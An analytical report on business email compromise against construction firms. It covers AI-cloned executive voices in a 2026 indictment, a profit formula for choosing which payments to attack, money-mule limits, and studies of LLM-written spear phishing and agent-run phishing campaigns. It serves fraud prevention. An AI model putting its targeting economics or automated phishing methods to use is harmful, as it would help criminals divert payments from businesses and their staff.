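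Losses from executive impersonation aren't limited to the payments a company has scheduled. The criminals who defrauded Arup could keep asking for transfers until the employee became suspicious, the accounts ran low or somebody else noticed. A project business can't estimate its possible loss from its payment schedule, because the loss depends on how much one employee can send in a week.

The method isn't limited to construction either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment USA v. Habeeb Audu Alade Kazeem Sodiq et al* describes an Ohio restaurant chain that received emails saying a supplier's payment details had changed. The chain sent nearly $2 million to the new account, almost the same amount as Appalachian State sent. The money quickly left that account through wire transfers to other banks. A restaurant chain has regular suppliers and a permanent finance department, so long supplier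 relationships, which project firms lack, are not a reliable defence by themselves.

A call-back would have prevented most of these losses, but a call to the wrong number can do harm. A careful clerk who called the fraudster's number in the Bernalillo County email could have recorded the change as verified, which would have given the next reviewer more reason to trust it.

### The indictment unsealed in New York in November 2026

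The largest alleged AI-assisted fraud of this kind became public on 5 November 2026, when prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", the current US administration's name for AI in general. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The term therefore doesn't mean that the defendants had unusually powerful tools.

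Police arrested two of the men in Spain, in June and August 2026, and the third in Britain in September. All three are still awaiting extradition, and the account below is only the prosecutors' version.

The group often began by emailing a company's accounting department, posing as its chief executive and asking for help with a confidential transaction. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, adds that the criminals sometimes sent messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign before arranging a call. In one approach, they told the employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which makes the deal look real and gives the employee a reason to keep it secret.

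The criminals then called the employee by phone or video, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The false chief executive referred the employee to a lawyer at a large international firm. The lawyer, also an impostor, eventually told the employee to wire the money.

The lawyer made the scheme stronger than a single false call because an employee who doubted the chief executive could check with a second person, apparently from an independent and respected firm. But the criminals had supplied both people. The telephone number in Bernalillo County's email had the same weakness, though here the employee would be checking with someone who had prepared for the conversation.

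AI may have contributed less to the lawyer's part. One defendant mainly played British lawyers and had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", according to ABC News. The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis charged in international AI fraud, money laundering scheme* says he also persuaded employees not to discuss the transaction with colleagues. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports, however, that the group also used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. A voice clone would be more useful for impersonating the chief executive, because an employee who has never met a particular London lawyer can't tell whether the voice is right. The criminals who targeted Tecnimont eight years earlier had reportedly needed only an actor to play the lawyer.

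Prosecutors allege that the scheme took more than $129 million. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six of the victims:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, UK | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
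| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

None of the six known victims is a construction or engineering firm. Their losses add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of total losses, so the other victims could include project businesses. But the known victims have no industry in common, and the story of a secret deal would work at almost any company with enough money in the bank. A contractor is exposed to this fraud mainly because it is a large company with a chief executive whose voice is public, and much less because of its projects.

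The group targeted thousands of companies, according to the indictment. If all the victims lost as much on average as the six, about 24 companies would have paid. Assuming 2,000 targets, that would be a success rate of 1.2%. This is a rough guess, because prosecutors may have listed unusually large losses and "targeted" could mean anything from a single email to a long video call. It suggests that the great majority of companies did not pay, even though the criminals had AI.

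ABC News reports that the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. If the thefts were spread evenly over those 20 months, about $77 million would fall in 2025, compared with $43 million if they were spread over three full calendar years. The higher amount makes it more likely that the FBI's figure for AI-related losses that year is too low.

After the transfers, the group moved the money through accounts in several countries and converted it into cryptocurrency. One defendant allegedly boasted of laundering more than $400 million in the previous three years. Such boasts are not very reliable, but if this one was true, most of his business came from other crimes, and fraudsters with a good voice clone could hire someone like him to launder the proceeds. The amount recovered from the scheme is not public.

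In October 2024, the operations department of a New York investment firm stopped a $2.85 million transfer that criminals had persuaded an employee to authorise. Edelson doesn't say what made the department suspicious, but the payment had to pass through people who had not been on the call. The criminals' demand for secrecy would have kept those people out of the conversation, though not out of the payment process. Other companies can use the same separation by having their payment system enforce an approval rule.

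### Where a check could have stopped each fraud

Employees find it socially harder to check a false request when it appears to come from a senior executive. A clerk who calls Rodgers Builders about its bank account is doing routine work. But an employee who calls the chief financial officer to ask whether a meeting was real risks looking foolish, and may believe that the call breaks a promise of confidentiality. A company can reduce that pressure by requiring a call for any payment above a set amount, so that employees don't have to decide whether to doubt an executive.

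The table lists each case under the earliest step where an ordinary precaution would probably have stopped it or limited the damage. Most cases fall under verification, whether or not they involved AI.

| Step | Case | Amount sent | Known recovery | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Cedar Rapids church, 2023 | More than $466,000 | Unknown | Better protection for the architect's mailbox, with a call to the contractor as a second defence |
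| Making the request | Arup, 2024 | HK$200 million | Unknown | A question during the recorded meeting, or a call to the real finance chief before the first transfer |
| Passing verification | Tecnimont's Indian arm, 2018 | About $18.6 million | Unknown | A call to the real chief executive through head office |
| Passing verification | MacEwan University, 2017 | About C$11.8 million | About C$10.9 million | A call to the supplier before changing its record |
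| Passing verification | Appalachian State University | $1.9 million | Unknown | A call to Rodgers Builders on a number already held |
| Passing verification | Bernalillo County | More than $447,000 | Unknown | A call to a number from the county's own records |
| Passing verification | Six listed victims in the New York indictment, 2024 to 2026 | About $31.9 million (alleged) | Unknown | A call to the chief executive or the law firm on an independently found number |
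| Passing verification | New York investment firm, October 2024 | Nothing | Not needed | The operations department stopped the $2.85 million transfer |
| Cashing out | Ohio restaurant chain | Nearly $2 million | Unknown | A call before paying, or a report to the bank before the money moved on |
| Cashing out | New South Wales construction company | A$41,800 | All of it | The remittance text to the supplier exposed the fraud in time for police to recover the money |

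## Working out what an attack costs and earns

Court records usually give the amount stolen, but rarely what the criminals spent on targeting companies that didn't pay. A fraud group has to cover the cost of those failures with the money from its few successes. A formula for the group's profit can show which payments are worth attacking, and how that would change if emails became cheaper to produce or banks froze stolen funds faster.

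### The smallest payment worth attacking

Profit = N × [p × V × (1 − r) × (1 − m) − c] − F

N is the number of targets, p the chance that a target pays, and V the size of the payment. Banks freeze or recall a share r of what victims send, and launderers keep a share m of the rest. The group spends c on each target, whether or not the target pays. F covers costs that don't depend on the number of targets, such as software and false identities.

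Another target is worth approaching if the amount in square brackets is above zero. Setting it to zero and solving for V gives the smallest payment worth attacking:

V* = c / [p × (1 − r) × (1 − m)]

The base case uses assumed figures for illustration. The group spends $200 on each target and one target in a thousand pays, so each success costs $200,000. Banks stop 40% of the money and launderers keep 40% of the rest, leaving the group with 36%. V* is therefore $200,000 divided by 0.36, or about $556,000.

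| Change to the base case | V* |
|---|---|
| None | $556,000 |
| Cost per target falls to $20 | $56,000 |
| Chance of payment doubles to 0.2% | $278,000 |
| Banks freeze or recall 70% | $1,111,000 |
| Launderers keep 10% | $370,000 |

The $900,000 progress payment from the earlier example is worth attacking in the base case. The group can expect $324 from each target and spends $200, so 1,000 such targets would earn an average profit of $124,000 before fixed costs. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 pays, which would lose the group $200,000. A small group may prefer frauds that pay less on average but succeed more often.

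The base case can't apply to ordinary BEC, because the mean reported loss in 2025 was only about $123,000, and a payment of that size would bring in $44 per target. If typical frauds make money, the groups behind them must spend less than about $44,000 per success, either because they spend far less than $200 on most targets or because more than one target in a thousand pays.

Criminals' own mailboxes suggest that both are true. *Behind the “From” Lines* (2022), by the email security company Agari, draws on 59,652 messages from ten criminal groups, most of which began BEC between 2016 and 2018. The groups gained 0.37 victims for every 100 first messages and asked for $35,500 on average. With the base-case shares for banks and launderers, each first message was worth about $47.

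The groups didn't need to spend much on people who ignored them. Of those who answered, 3.97% became victims, which implies that about one recipient in eleven answered. If a first message costs $1 and the group spends $200 on each person who replies, the average cost per target is about $20. At Agari's success rate, that lowers V* to roughly $14,700.

Business email compromise no longer happens only to large corporations, as Cisco Talos' *The democratisation of business email compromise fraud* warns, but this change began before chatbots. The groups Agari studied were already attacking small businesses and estate agents with short messages, and used a commercial grammar checker to tidy their English.

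### Why researched attacks need large payments

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research separated attacks such as spam, whose cost hardly rises with the number of targets, from attacks that take work on each target. One documented spam campaign earned $2,800 from 350 million emails. For the same $2,800, a criminal who put an hour of minimum-wage work into each target could reach 386 people.

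Personal detail makes a message more convincing, but not by nearly enough to offset its smaller reach. In an experiment that Herley cites, 72% of recipients fell for targeted phishing and 16% for a generic version. Targeting raised the success rate 4.5-fold, but the difference in reach is roughly 900,000-fold. A criminal who researches each target therefore has to take much more from each victim.

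That works only if a few targets hold much of the money and the criminal can tell which ones they are. Construction meets both conditions unusually well because many contract awards are public, whereas an outsider would struggle to find out what a restaurant chain owes its meat supplier.

Choosing targets is hard when few of them would ever pay. Herley's later *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives the example of a criminal who needs one attack in 20 to succeed when only one target in 10,000 is viable. The criminal would need a visible sign that is 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

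Large payments make this problem much easier. With the base-case costs and a payment of $123,000, about 0.45% of targets would have to pay for the group to break even, so it would need a sign about 4.5 times as common among payers as among other targets. With a $900,000 payment, it could approach companies at random from a list of projects and still make money on average. Oludayo Adeagbo's group did something close to this with the project lists it bought.

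### The cash-out limit

A group also needs somewhere to receive the money. Whatever it steals, the amount it can move on has a ceiling:

Money moved on ≤ usable accounts × what each account can pass before its bank blocks it

In this example, a group can move at most $2.7 million a year through its accounts. In the base case, banks stop 40% of each $900,000 payment and $540,000 gets through, so the group reaches its limit after five payments. The table shows the effect of a fall in the cost per target from $200 to $20, with and without that limit.

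| | $200 per target, with ceiling | $20 per target, with ceiling | $20 per target, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Spending on targets | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payments obtained | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Sent by victims | $4.5 million | $4.5 million | $45 million |
| Moved through accounts | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | $27 million |
| Left after launderers' share | $1.62 million | $1.62 million | $16.2 million |
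| Profit before fixed costs | $620,000 | $1.52 million | $15.2 million |

With the ceiling in place, cheaper messages save the group $900,000 but don't increase victims' losses. A further cut to $2 per target would add only $90,000 to the profit, because little spending is left to cut. More convincing messages would have much the same effect, since the group would reach its five payments with fewer targets.

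The ceiling can move, though. At $200 per target, the group can afford to give launderers at most 63% of the money that gets through. At $20, it can afford up to 96%. Groups that save on messages may therefore offer more for accounts, and higher pay may attract more people willing to open them. A small group that expects one success a year may be far below its ceiling, in which case cheaper messages would lead to more thefts.

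The idea that accounts are the bottleneck comes from research on stolen bank passwords. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) starts from Regulation E, a US rule that requires banks to refund consumers for unauthorised transfers. A thief who moves money out of a victim's account will lose it when the bank reverses the transfer. The thief therefore needs a mule, who receives the reversible transfer and sends on money that the bank can't get back. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the money back from the mule. In the paper's example of a $100 theft, the mule keeps $10, forwards $90 and ends up $90 out of pocket.

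They conclude that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft. If criminals already have more passwords than they can use, stopping a few password thefts won't reduce fraud at all. Part of their evidence is phishers' choice of targets. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, which handled $12 billion in transactions. The four largest US financial firms each managed $0.85 trillion to $1.4 trillion, but together they attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks. PayPal was designed for sending money to strangers, whereas getting money out of a Fidelity savings account was much harder.

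The two researchers' other evidence is weaker. Stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, and the researchers attributed this to a shortage of money mules. But in earlier work they had attributed the low prices to the number of cheats in underground markets. Both explanations could be right, and it is impossible to tell from the prices alone how much each contributed.

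*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) bases its argument on the fact that account holders can always repudiate transfers made with a stolen password. In a payment diversion, the victim's own staff authorise the transfer, so there is no automatic refund, and the payer may not notice the fraud for weeks. A receiving account can therefore last longer and pass more money, which makes receiving accounts less of a bottleneck than in password theft.

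The amount of money that can pass through one account varies widely. Arup's employee sent HK$200 million to five accounts, an average of about US$5.1 million each. *Defendant Extradited To Face Charges Related To International Bank Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) describes a laundering ring whose members allegedly registered over 1,000 fake businesses between December 2017 and November 2022 and opened bank accounts in their names. The ring, whose victims included construction companies and city governments, allegedly caused actual losses of over $60 million, or about $60,000 per fake business.

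That is about half of one average BEC loss, so many of the businesses may have received a single payment or none. Herley similarly says that criminals can use a mule in password theft only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. The ring would have had to register about 17 businesses a month for five years, which it would probably not have done if a few accounts had been enough.

Members of the ring allegedly tried to steal over $150 million in total and failed to get about $90 million of it, or roughly 60%. That 60% is better read as a rough upper limit on the share that banks froze or recalled for this ring, because the $90 million may include payments that victims never sent, which should be counted in the chance of payment instead. Using 60% as the banks' share would raise V* to about $833,000.

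A group is also limited in how fast it can use each account. Florêncio and Herley point out that moving money slowly gives victims time to notice the theft, while moving it quickly makes the account look suspicious to its bank. A mule who receives a very large sum may also keep it. The 40% share that banks stop is therefore not fixed, and would probably rise as the group pushed more money through each account.

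This analysis partly conflicts with advice from Cisco Talos, which identifies message delivery as the most effective point to disrupt in its crime script for BEC, for instance by limiting email accounts that suddenly send a lot of mail. If a group has more victims ready to pay than bank accounts to receive their money, blocking a tenth of its messages changes very little. Blocking would help if it stopped nearly all the messages, or if the group had bank accounts to spare.

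### How the groups divide the work

Criminologists have studied these groups much less than the losses justify. Cross and Gillett (2020), in *Exploiting trust for financial gain*, reviewed what was known about BEC and found little academic research. Most of the evidence since then comes from police files, prosecutions and a few interviews.

*Cybercriminal networks in the UK and Beyond* (Lusthaus, Kleemans and colleagues, 2023) covers ten closed cybercrime investigations, drawing on case files and interviews with investigators. One concerned a BEC group of Nigerian offenders based in Britain that made over £500,000. Its fraudsters collected email passwords by phishing, then picked out the business accounts. A separate network of mules received and distributed the victims' money. The head of that network, a convicted criminal with a background in gangs, seems to have controlled people partly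 through his reputation.

The fraudsters and launderers apparently didn't trust each other. They kept screenshots of frauds and money movements as proof that each had done its part, and police later used the screenshots as evidence. Mistrust makes this business harder to run because nobody can sue for unpaid commission. Using a language model to write better emails wouldn't stop a launderer from keeping the money.

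Because mule networks looked much alike in the BEC, auction fraud and malware cases, Lusthaus and colleagues suggested that one network could serve several kinds of crime. If so, BEC groups have to compete with other fraudsters for mule accounts. The growth of investment fraud might then make accounts scarcer for invoice fraudsters, although nobody seems to have measured this.

Lazarus' interviews with an alleged leader in the Black Axe, a Nigerian confraternity with members abroad, suggest a looser arrangement. LSE reports that Lazarus found no fixed hierarchy. The person with the most relevant skills led each fraud and might take orders in the next. The group recruited money mules, often university students, when it needed them.

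Prosecutors tend to describe fraud groups that are organized more like companies. *Ghanaian Nationals Extradited for Roles in $100M Romance and Wire Fraud Ring* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) reports that the accused sent much of their money to "chairmen" in West Africa who directed the others. *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, 2026) describes a $38 million scheme whose US leader had accounts opened in several states, tracked incoming payments and told others how to launder them. One of his subordinates set up shell companies and managed the people who created false identities.

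These descriptions may cover different parts of the same trade. Lusthaus and colleagues found that mule networks were hierarchical, although their cases overall ranged from loosely to tightly structured. Somebody has to keep track of dozens of accounts and the people who hold them, whereas two fraudsters can work together on one invoice and then part. A ring with hundreds of shell companies also has fixed costs, so it needs a steady supply of thefts, while a temporary team can stop when business is poor.

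Recruiting mules through romance scams takes longer than defrauding a company. In Agari's mailboxes, the average BEC attack was active for less than three days, while a romance scam ran for 25 days and took 235 messages. The Ghanaian group allegedly persuaded some of its romance victims to launder money taken from others. Romance scams also earn money directly from their victims.

This weakens the argument that cheaply generated text can't raise the limit on cashing out. A chatbot that can write to finance clerks can also write to lonely people, and romance scams need far more writing than payment fraud does. It would help less with setting up a fake business, which needs registration papers and a bank willing to open an account.

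### What launderers charge

Figures for mule commissions are hard to find. Prosecutors' announcements usually give the total loss and the length of the sentences, but not how much each person kept. The 10% commission in Florêncio and Herley's $100 example is their assumption, used to show how the money moves.

The best figure for a launderer's cut from a court case comes from Margo Williams, the accountant in the Cedar Rapids fraud, who earned roughly 3% of what she laundered. If launderers generally kept only 3%, V* would fall from $556,000 to about $344,000. But 3% is what one mule earned, and people who help out of love, as she claimed she did, or without knowing they are laundering money, will accept less than a professional.

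The launderers' share in the formula also has to cover others such as recruiters, managers and the people who turn the money into something the group can spend. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Nigerian National Pleads Guilty to Series of Multi-Million Dollar Business Email Compromise* (2026) describes a case with over $50 million in losses from BEC and related romance schemes. The money went through shell companies and unsuspecting middlemen, and some of it then went into luxury watches and an illegal money exchange, with each step presumably adding a cost.

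On the $38 million in the Florida case, a 3% commission would be $1.1 million and a 40% commission $15.2 million, and no public evidence shows which is closer. Commissions may also vary between frauds, since a company account that can receive $1 million is worth more than a student's account. Low commissions wouldn't prove that mules are plentiful, because a group that recruits them through romance scams may respond to scarcity by spending weeks on correspondence rather than paying more.

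The formula leaves out the risk of prison. The four Florida defendants received sentences of three to 17 years, and all had handled money in the United States. Lusthaus and colleagues found the same pattern in Britain, where police can arrest mules and their managers but often can't reach organisers abroad. Arrests therefore probably work mainly by removing accounts and making launderers charge more.

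### Where the formula can mislead

In the formula, a criminal's chance of being paid does not depend on how much they ask for. That is roughly true of invoice fraud, where the payer already expects a bill of a certain size. It is less true when the criminal poses as a chief executive, because they have to choose an amount and larger amounts attract more checks.

A company might require a second approver for payments above $250,000. If a false request has a 0.2% chance of success below that threshold and a 0.05% chance above it, a request just under $250,000 is worth $500 on average before banks and launderers take their shares. Above the threshold, the criminal would have to ask for $1 million to make the same average amount. Requests would therefore tend to cluster just below the threshold. Lusthaus and colleagues saw something similar in their BEC case, where the group kept adjusting to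 changes in banks' payment thresholds.

Researching a target adds to the cost but also raises the chance of payment, because it makes the request more convincing. The New York indictment of November 2026 shows how much a group can sometimes afford to spend on this. With the earlier rough guess that 1.2% of targets paid, and the six listed victims' average loss of $5.3 million, each target would have been worth about $23,000 to the group after the base-case deductions. The group could pay an actor for several weeks per target, so it would care much more about whether AI made the call convincing than whether it made the call cheaper.

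Targets aren't always separate, because one hacked mailbox at an architecture firm can expose every project the firm is working on. The break-in is then closer to a fixed cost. If the criminals change a supplier record, V should cover every payment they can expect to capture, not just the next one.

Groups also learn from experience. In the base case, attacking 1,000 payments of $500,000 loses $20,000 on average, so judged by V* alone they are not worth attacking. But if the experience raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, the next 1,000 attacks earn $70,000 on average, which more than covers the early loss. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet* (2023), from the Australian Institute of Criminology, notes that offenders adapt quickly to new laws and regulations. Groups learn slowly who will pay, because only one target in a thousand does. They learn much faster who will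 answer, because a group like those Agari studied gets about 90 replies from 1,000 messages.

Lusthaus and colleagues found that tactics changed over the years but the basic business models changed little. Criminals are therefore likely to find a way around a company's approval threshold, but less likely to develop a fraud that needs no bank account.

The criminals in the evidence are also not a random sample. Lusthaus and colleagues deliberately chose serious and international cases, and prosecutors announce the large ones. Agari could identify several of its criminals because they had used the same email accounts for fraud and for services such as Facebook and Uber. More careful groups may succeed more often, and beginners who gave up after 200 unanswered emails are missing from the evidence.

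A business shouldn't treat V* as a safe limit for its own payments, since a group with lower costs has a lower V*. The formula is more reliable for comparisons. If most potential victims used call-backs, and these stopped nine in ten of the frauds that now succeed, V* in the base case would rise tenfold to about $5.6 million. A single company that adopts call-backs should expect false requests to continue, because it won't change what criminals find profitable and they can't see its procedures from outside.

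## What tailored phishing and agents change, and whether filters and training still help

In the base case, a group spends $200 on each target, and most of that pays for people's time. Somebody has to find out who owes money to whom, write a believable message and answer the replies. A language model, a type of generative AI that produces text, can do much of this for a few cents. It is harder to establish how well it does the work and how many criminals use it this way.

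### What a language model can take over

Automated research works unusually well on construction because much of the information about a project is public but scattered. The price may be in an award notice, the start date in council minutes and the project manager's name in a press release. A person might need an hour to find and combine these details, while a model can extract them from the text in seconds and do the same for every award a state published that year. It can't find unpublished details, which usually include the date of the next progress payment and what a supplier's invoices look like.

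A hacked mailbox supplies those details. A model can search years of messages for unpaid invoices, then write in the style of whoever usually sends them, in any major language. Fluency in both languages removes an obstacle for fraudsters on a project where, for instance, a Norwegian owner pays a Korean shipyard. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used AI for translation, impersonation, scripts and keeping victims engaged.

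AI may save criminals the most work in answering replies. Microsoft (2026) reports that 87% to 92% of first messages in BEC in the second quarter of 2026 were generic lines such as "Are you at your desk?" Only 3% to 8% asked for a particular transaction or document. A model can hardly improve on such a generic line, and most of the criminals' work begins when somebody answers it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam whose operators used an automated chatbot alongside prompts they typed themselves. Nothing obvious prevents a group from using the same arrangement on finance clerks.

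### Experiments that sent real emails

In an early experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 people in four groups, as reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). Generic emails got 12% of recipients to click on a link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. The team first published these click rates in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

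If the groups were similar in size, each had about 25 people, and the true rate for AI could lie between about a third and nearly three-quarters. Groups of that size are enough to show that tailored emails beat generic ones, but not that AI matches an expert. The experts also had a harder job, because they wrote about a cross-disciplinary project that would interest many recipients, while the AI tailored its emails to individuals.

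Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarized the results in a profile, chose a plausible false sender and wrote the email. This took about 45 seconds and cost $0.03 per person. The click rate was 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person. It was 24.2% for 100 personal emails on which a researcher spent seven minutes each.

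The team concluded that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute behind the study, gives 2.4 times, which matches the comparison with the human-written generic email. Both figures probably overstate the effect, because the people in the groups were different. Everyone who got a personalised email had some information online, and most of those who got a generic one had none. The researchers did send generic emails to 600 people with information online, and those people clicked more often than the others:

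| Information found online | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Averaged over the three groups with information online, the click rate was about 10.4% for personalised emails and 5.9% for generic ones. Personalisation therefore multiplied clicks by about 1.8, which is still a large effect for a cost of three cents.

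People with the most information online were the least likely to click. The researchers found that longer profiles led the models to paraphrase and drift off topic, so the emails contained fewer solid facts about the recipient. A contractor with hundreds of published projects is therefore not necessarily the easiest target for automated phishing. But the experiment used small models that the team could run on its own computer, and a stronger model would probably handle a long profile better.

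The two experiments gave different results on whether AI matches a skilled person. In the smaller one it did, but in the larger one the person got more than twice as many clicks. The experiments used different models and different human-written emails, so it's hard to say which result better applies to a criminal using a current model. The gap seems to be closing. In a 2023 experiment with 112 people that Czybik and colleagues review, GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44%, against up to 79% for emails that people had written using psychological techniques.

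None of these people paid an invoice or changed a supplier's bank details. The university emails were mostly about matters such as conferences and collaborations, and clicking on an invitation takes little effort. A payment is diverted only if a clerk believes the request, acts on it and gets it past anyone else who must approve it. Tailoring may attract people who are only curious, in which case clicks could double without any increase in diverted payments.

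Click rates are more relevant to break-ins, where a click can lead to a stolen password. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to measuring password theft because it counted opens, clicks and data entry separately. The experiment covered 9,129 people at a university and used emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. AI-written emails did about as well as human-written ones, and better on every measure in one of the three scenarios.

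### Experiments that only scored the messages

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails and asked what they would do, because researchers can't easily send employees deceptive emails that name their real colleagues. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. Across 1,436 ratings, the odds of a worker saying they'd click rose by 28% with each level. If 20% said they'd click at the lowest level, about 34% would say so at the highest.

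Wrong details and requests through an unusual channel made people suspicious. An outsider targeting a construction project from public records may get details wrong, for example by naming a site manager who has left. The correct details in the study came from the participants themselves, but a real attacker could find similar ones in a hacked mailbox. The participants also knew that every email was fake, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would do when busy at work.

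Many other studies rely on language models to judge the messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared about 18,000 AI emails, generated from 200 public Instagram profiles, with 4,000 real phishing emails. Three language models did most of the scoring, with some checks by people and a separate user study, and the AI emails were rated more personal and believable. But a model may favour the fluent, detailed prose that models write. A typical AI email also contained only one or two facts from the profile, and most of its names and places were invented. Given Francia and colleagues' findings on wrong details, real recipients might find these emails less convincing than the scores suggest.

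An agent could also build the fake login page that a phishing email links to. Malloy and Bissyande (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, asked 40 models to copy a website and collected 200 attempts. The results varied widely, and many of the models produced no working page. The study measured how closely screenshots matched the original and didn't test whether anyone would type in a password. Several of the models tested are also well behind current ones.

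### What criminals do with AI

Between 3 and 5 August 2026, somebody sent more than a million emails that tried to get companies' accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 each. According to Microsoft (2026), each email appeared to be from the company's own chief executive or another senior manager, approving an invoice from the software company ServiceNow, which had no part in the fraud. Below the approval was the invoice, addressed to the right company, followed by an invented exchange in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase.

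The fraud combined executive impersonation with a false invoice, so it looked to the clerk as if the boss had already agreed to the debt. The work was careless in places, with "forwarded" messages that lacked the usual headers and a subject line that referred to an "ACH Parment".

Microsoft suspects the criminals used AI, because the code behind the emails has long explanatory comments and very uniform sections. But it says these signs don't establish how much of the content AI produced. The story and invoice numbers stayed much the same across the emails, and mainly the names changed. AI may therefore have written one good template that an ordinary script filled in a million times.

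Microsoft doesn't say how many companies paid. If one recipient in a thousand had, victims would have sent about $50 million and the group would have needed somewhere to receive a thousand transfers. The real rate was almost certainly far lower, but the campaign could still have been profitable. A million emails at three cents each cost $30,000, and two payments of $50,000 would bring in $36,000 after the base-case deductions.

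An earlier campaign, which Microsoft describes in its quarterly figures, is more worrying for contractors even though it apparently needed only a script. On 1 June 2026 it reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The first batch of emails, sent in the names of sales executives, asked for the company's ageing report, which lists customers with unpaid invoices. A criminal with a contractor's ageing report would know which project owners owe the contractor money, how much and for how long, which is most of the research needed for an invoice fraud.

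The best evidence of agents running a phishing operation comes from espionage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group with links to the Russian state that used AI to research and register domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. The human operator mainly refined the instructions. The group copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. A fraudster could use the same steps to find unpaid invoices, but would then have to get somebody to pay.

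The financially motivated criminals in these cases mostly stole data and demanded money for it. One Russian-speaking group also used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, get past the identity checks and keep the verified accounts for later. Such automation could help criminals cash out stolen money. Four fraud cases that Anthropic (2025) published in August involve profiling victims from stolen data, a shop for stolen cards, a romance-scam bot and false identities, but none is about invoice fraud.

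Other evidence suggests that most criminals use AI in fairly shallow ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that they tend to add it to their existing methods rather than build new ones around it. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that they typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Microsoft's data on first messages also suggest shallow use. In June 2026, fewer than 0.4% of BEC emails began with a request to pay an invoice, down from about 3.6% in March. A group with a good automated research system would have little reason to open with "Are you at your desk?" instead.

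However, AI companies can see only what happens on their own services. They can't see a group that runs an open model on its own computer, as Czybik and colleagues did. The companies also choose their most striking cases to publish, so their reports can't show what share of fraud involves agents.

A more precise figure is widely cited, but it means less than it seems to. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 56 studies, cites an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 82.6% as the proportion of phishing emails that AI generated. An email that a criminal wrote and had a chatbot correct for grammar would fit the first description but not really the second.

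### Which payments are worth attacking at $2 per target

The three cents in the university experiment paid for research and a first email, but not for handling replies. At Agari's reply rate of about one in eleven, spending $200 worth of a person's time on each reply costs about $19 per target, however cheap the first email is. The cost per target falls to $2 only if AI also handles most of the correspondence, so that each reply costs the group about $20.

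The table shows V*, the smallest payment worth attacking, with the other base-case assumptions unchanged.

| Who does the work | Cost per target | V* |
|---|---|---|
| People do all of it | $200 | $556,000 |
| AI does the research and first email, people handle replies | $19 | $53,000 |
| AI also handles most of the replies | $2 | $5,600 |

Lower costs change little for the $900,000 progress payment, which was already worth attacking at $200 per target. A group might even keep using people, because seven minutes of human work more than doubled the click rate in the university experiment. At $20 an hour, those minutes cost about $2.30. If payments rose in the same proportion as clicks, the human work would add more than $400 to the expected return from each $900,000 target.

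The bigger change is for small subcontractors. A $20,000 payment to a scaffolding firm is worth $7.20 per target to the group, so an attack would lose money at a cost of $200 per target but makes a profit at $2. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) predicted this kind of shift, arguing that AI makes tailored phishing cheap enough to replace generic phishing as the criminal's best option. Small firms, long used to generic fraud, can now expect emails that name the job, the main contractor and the person who signs off their work.

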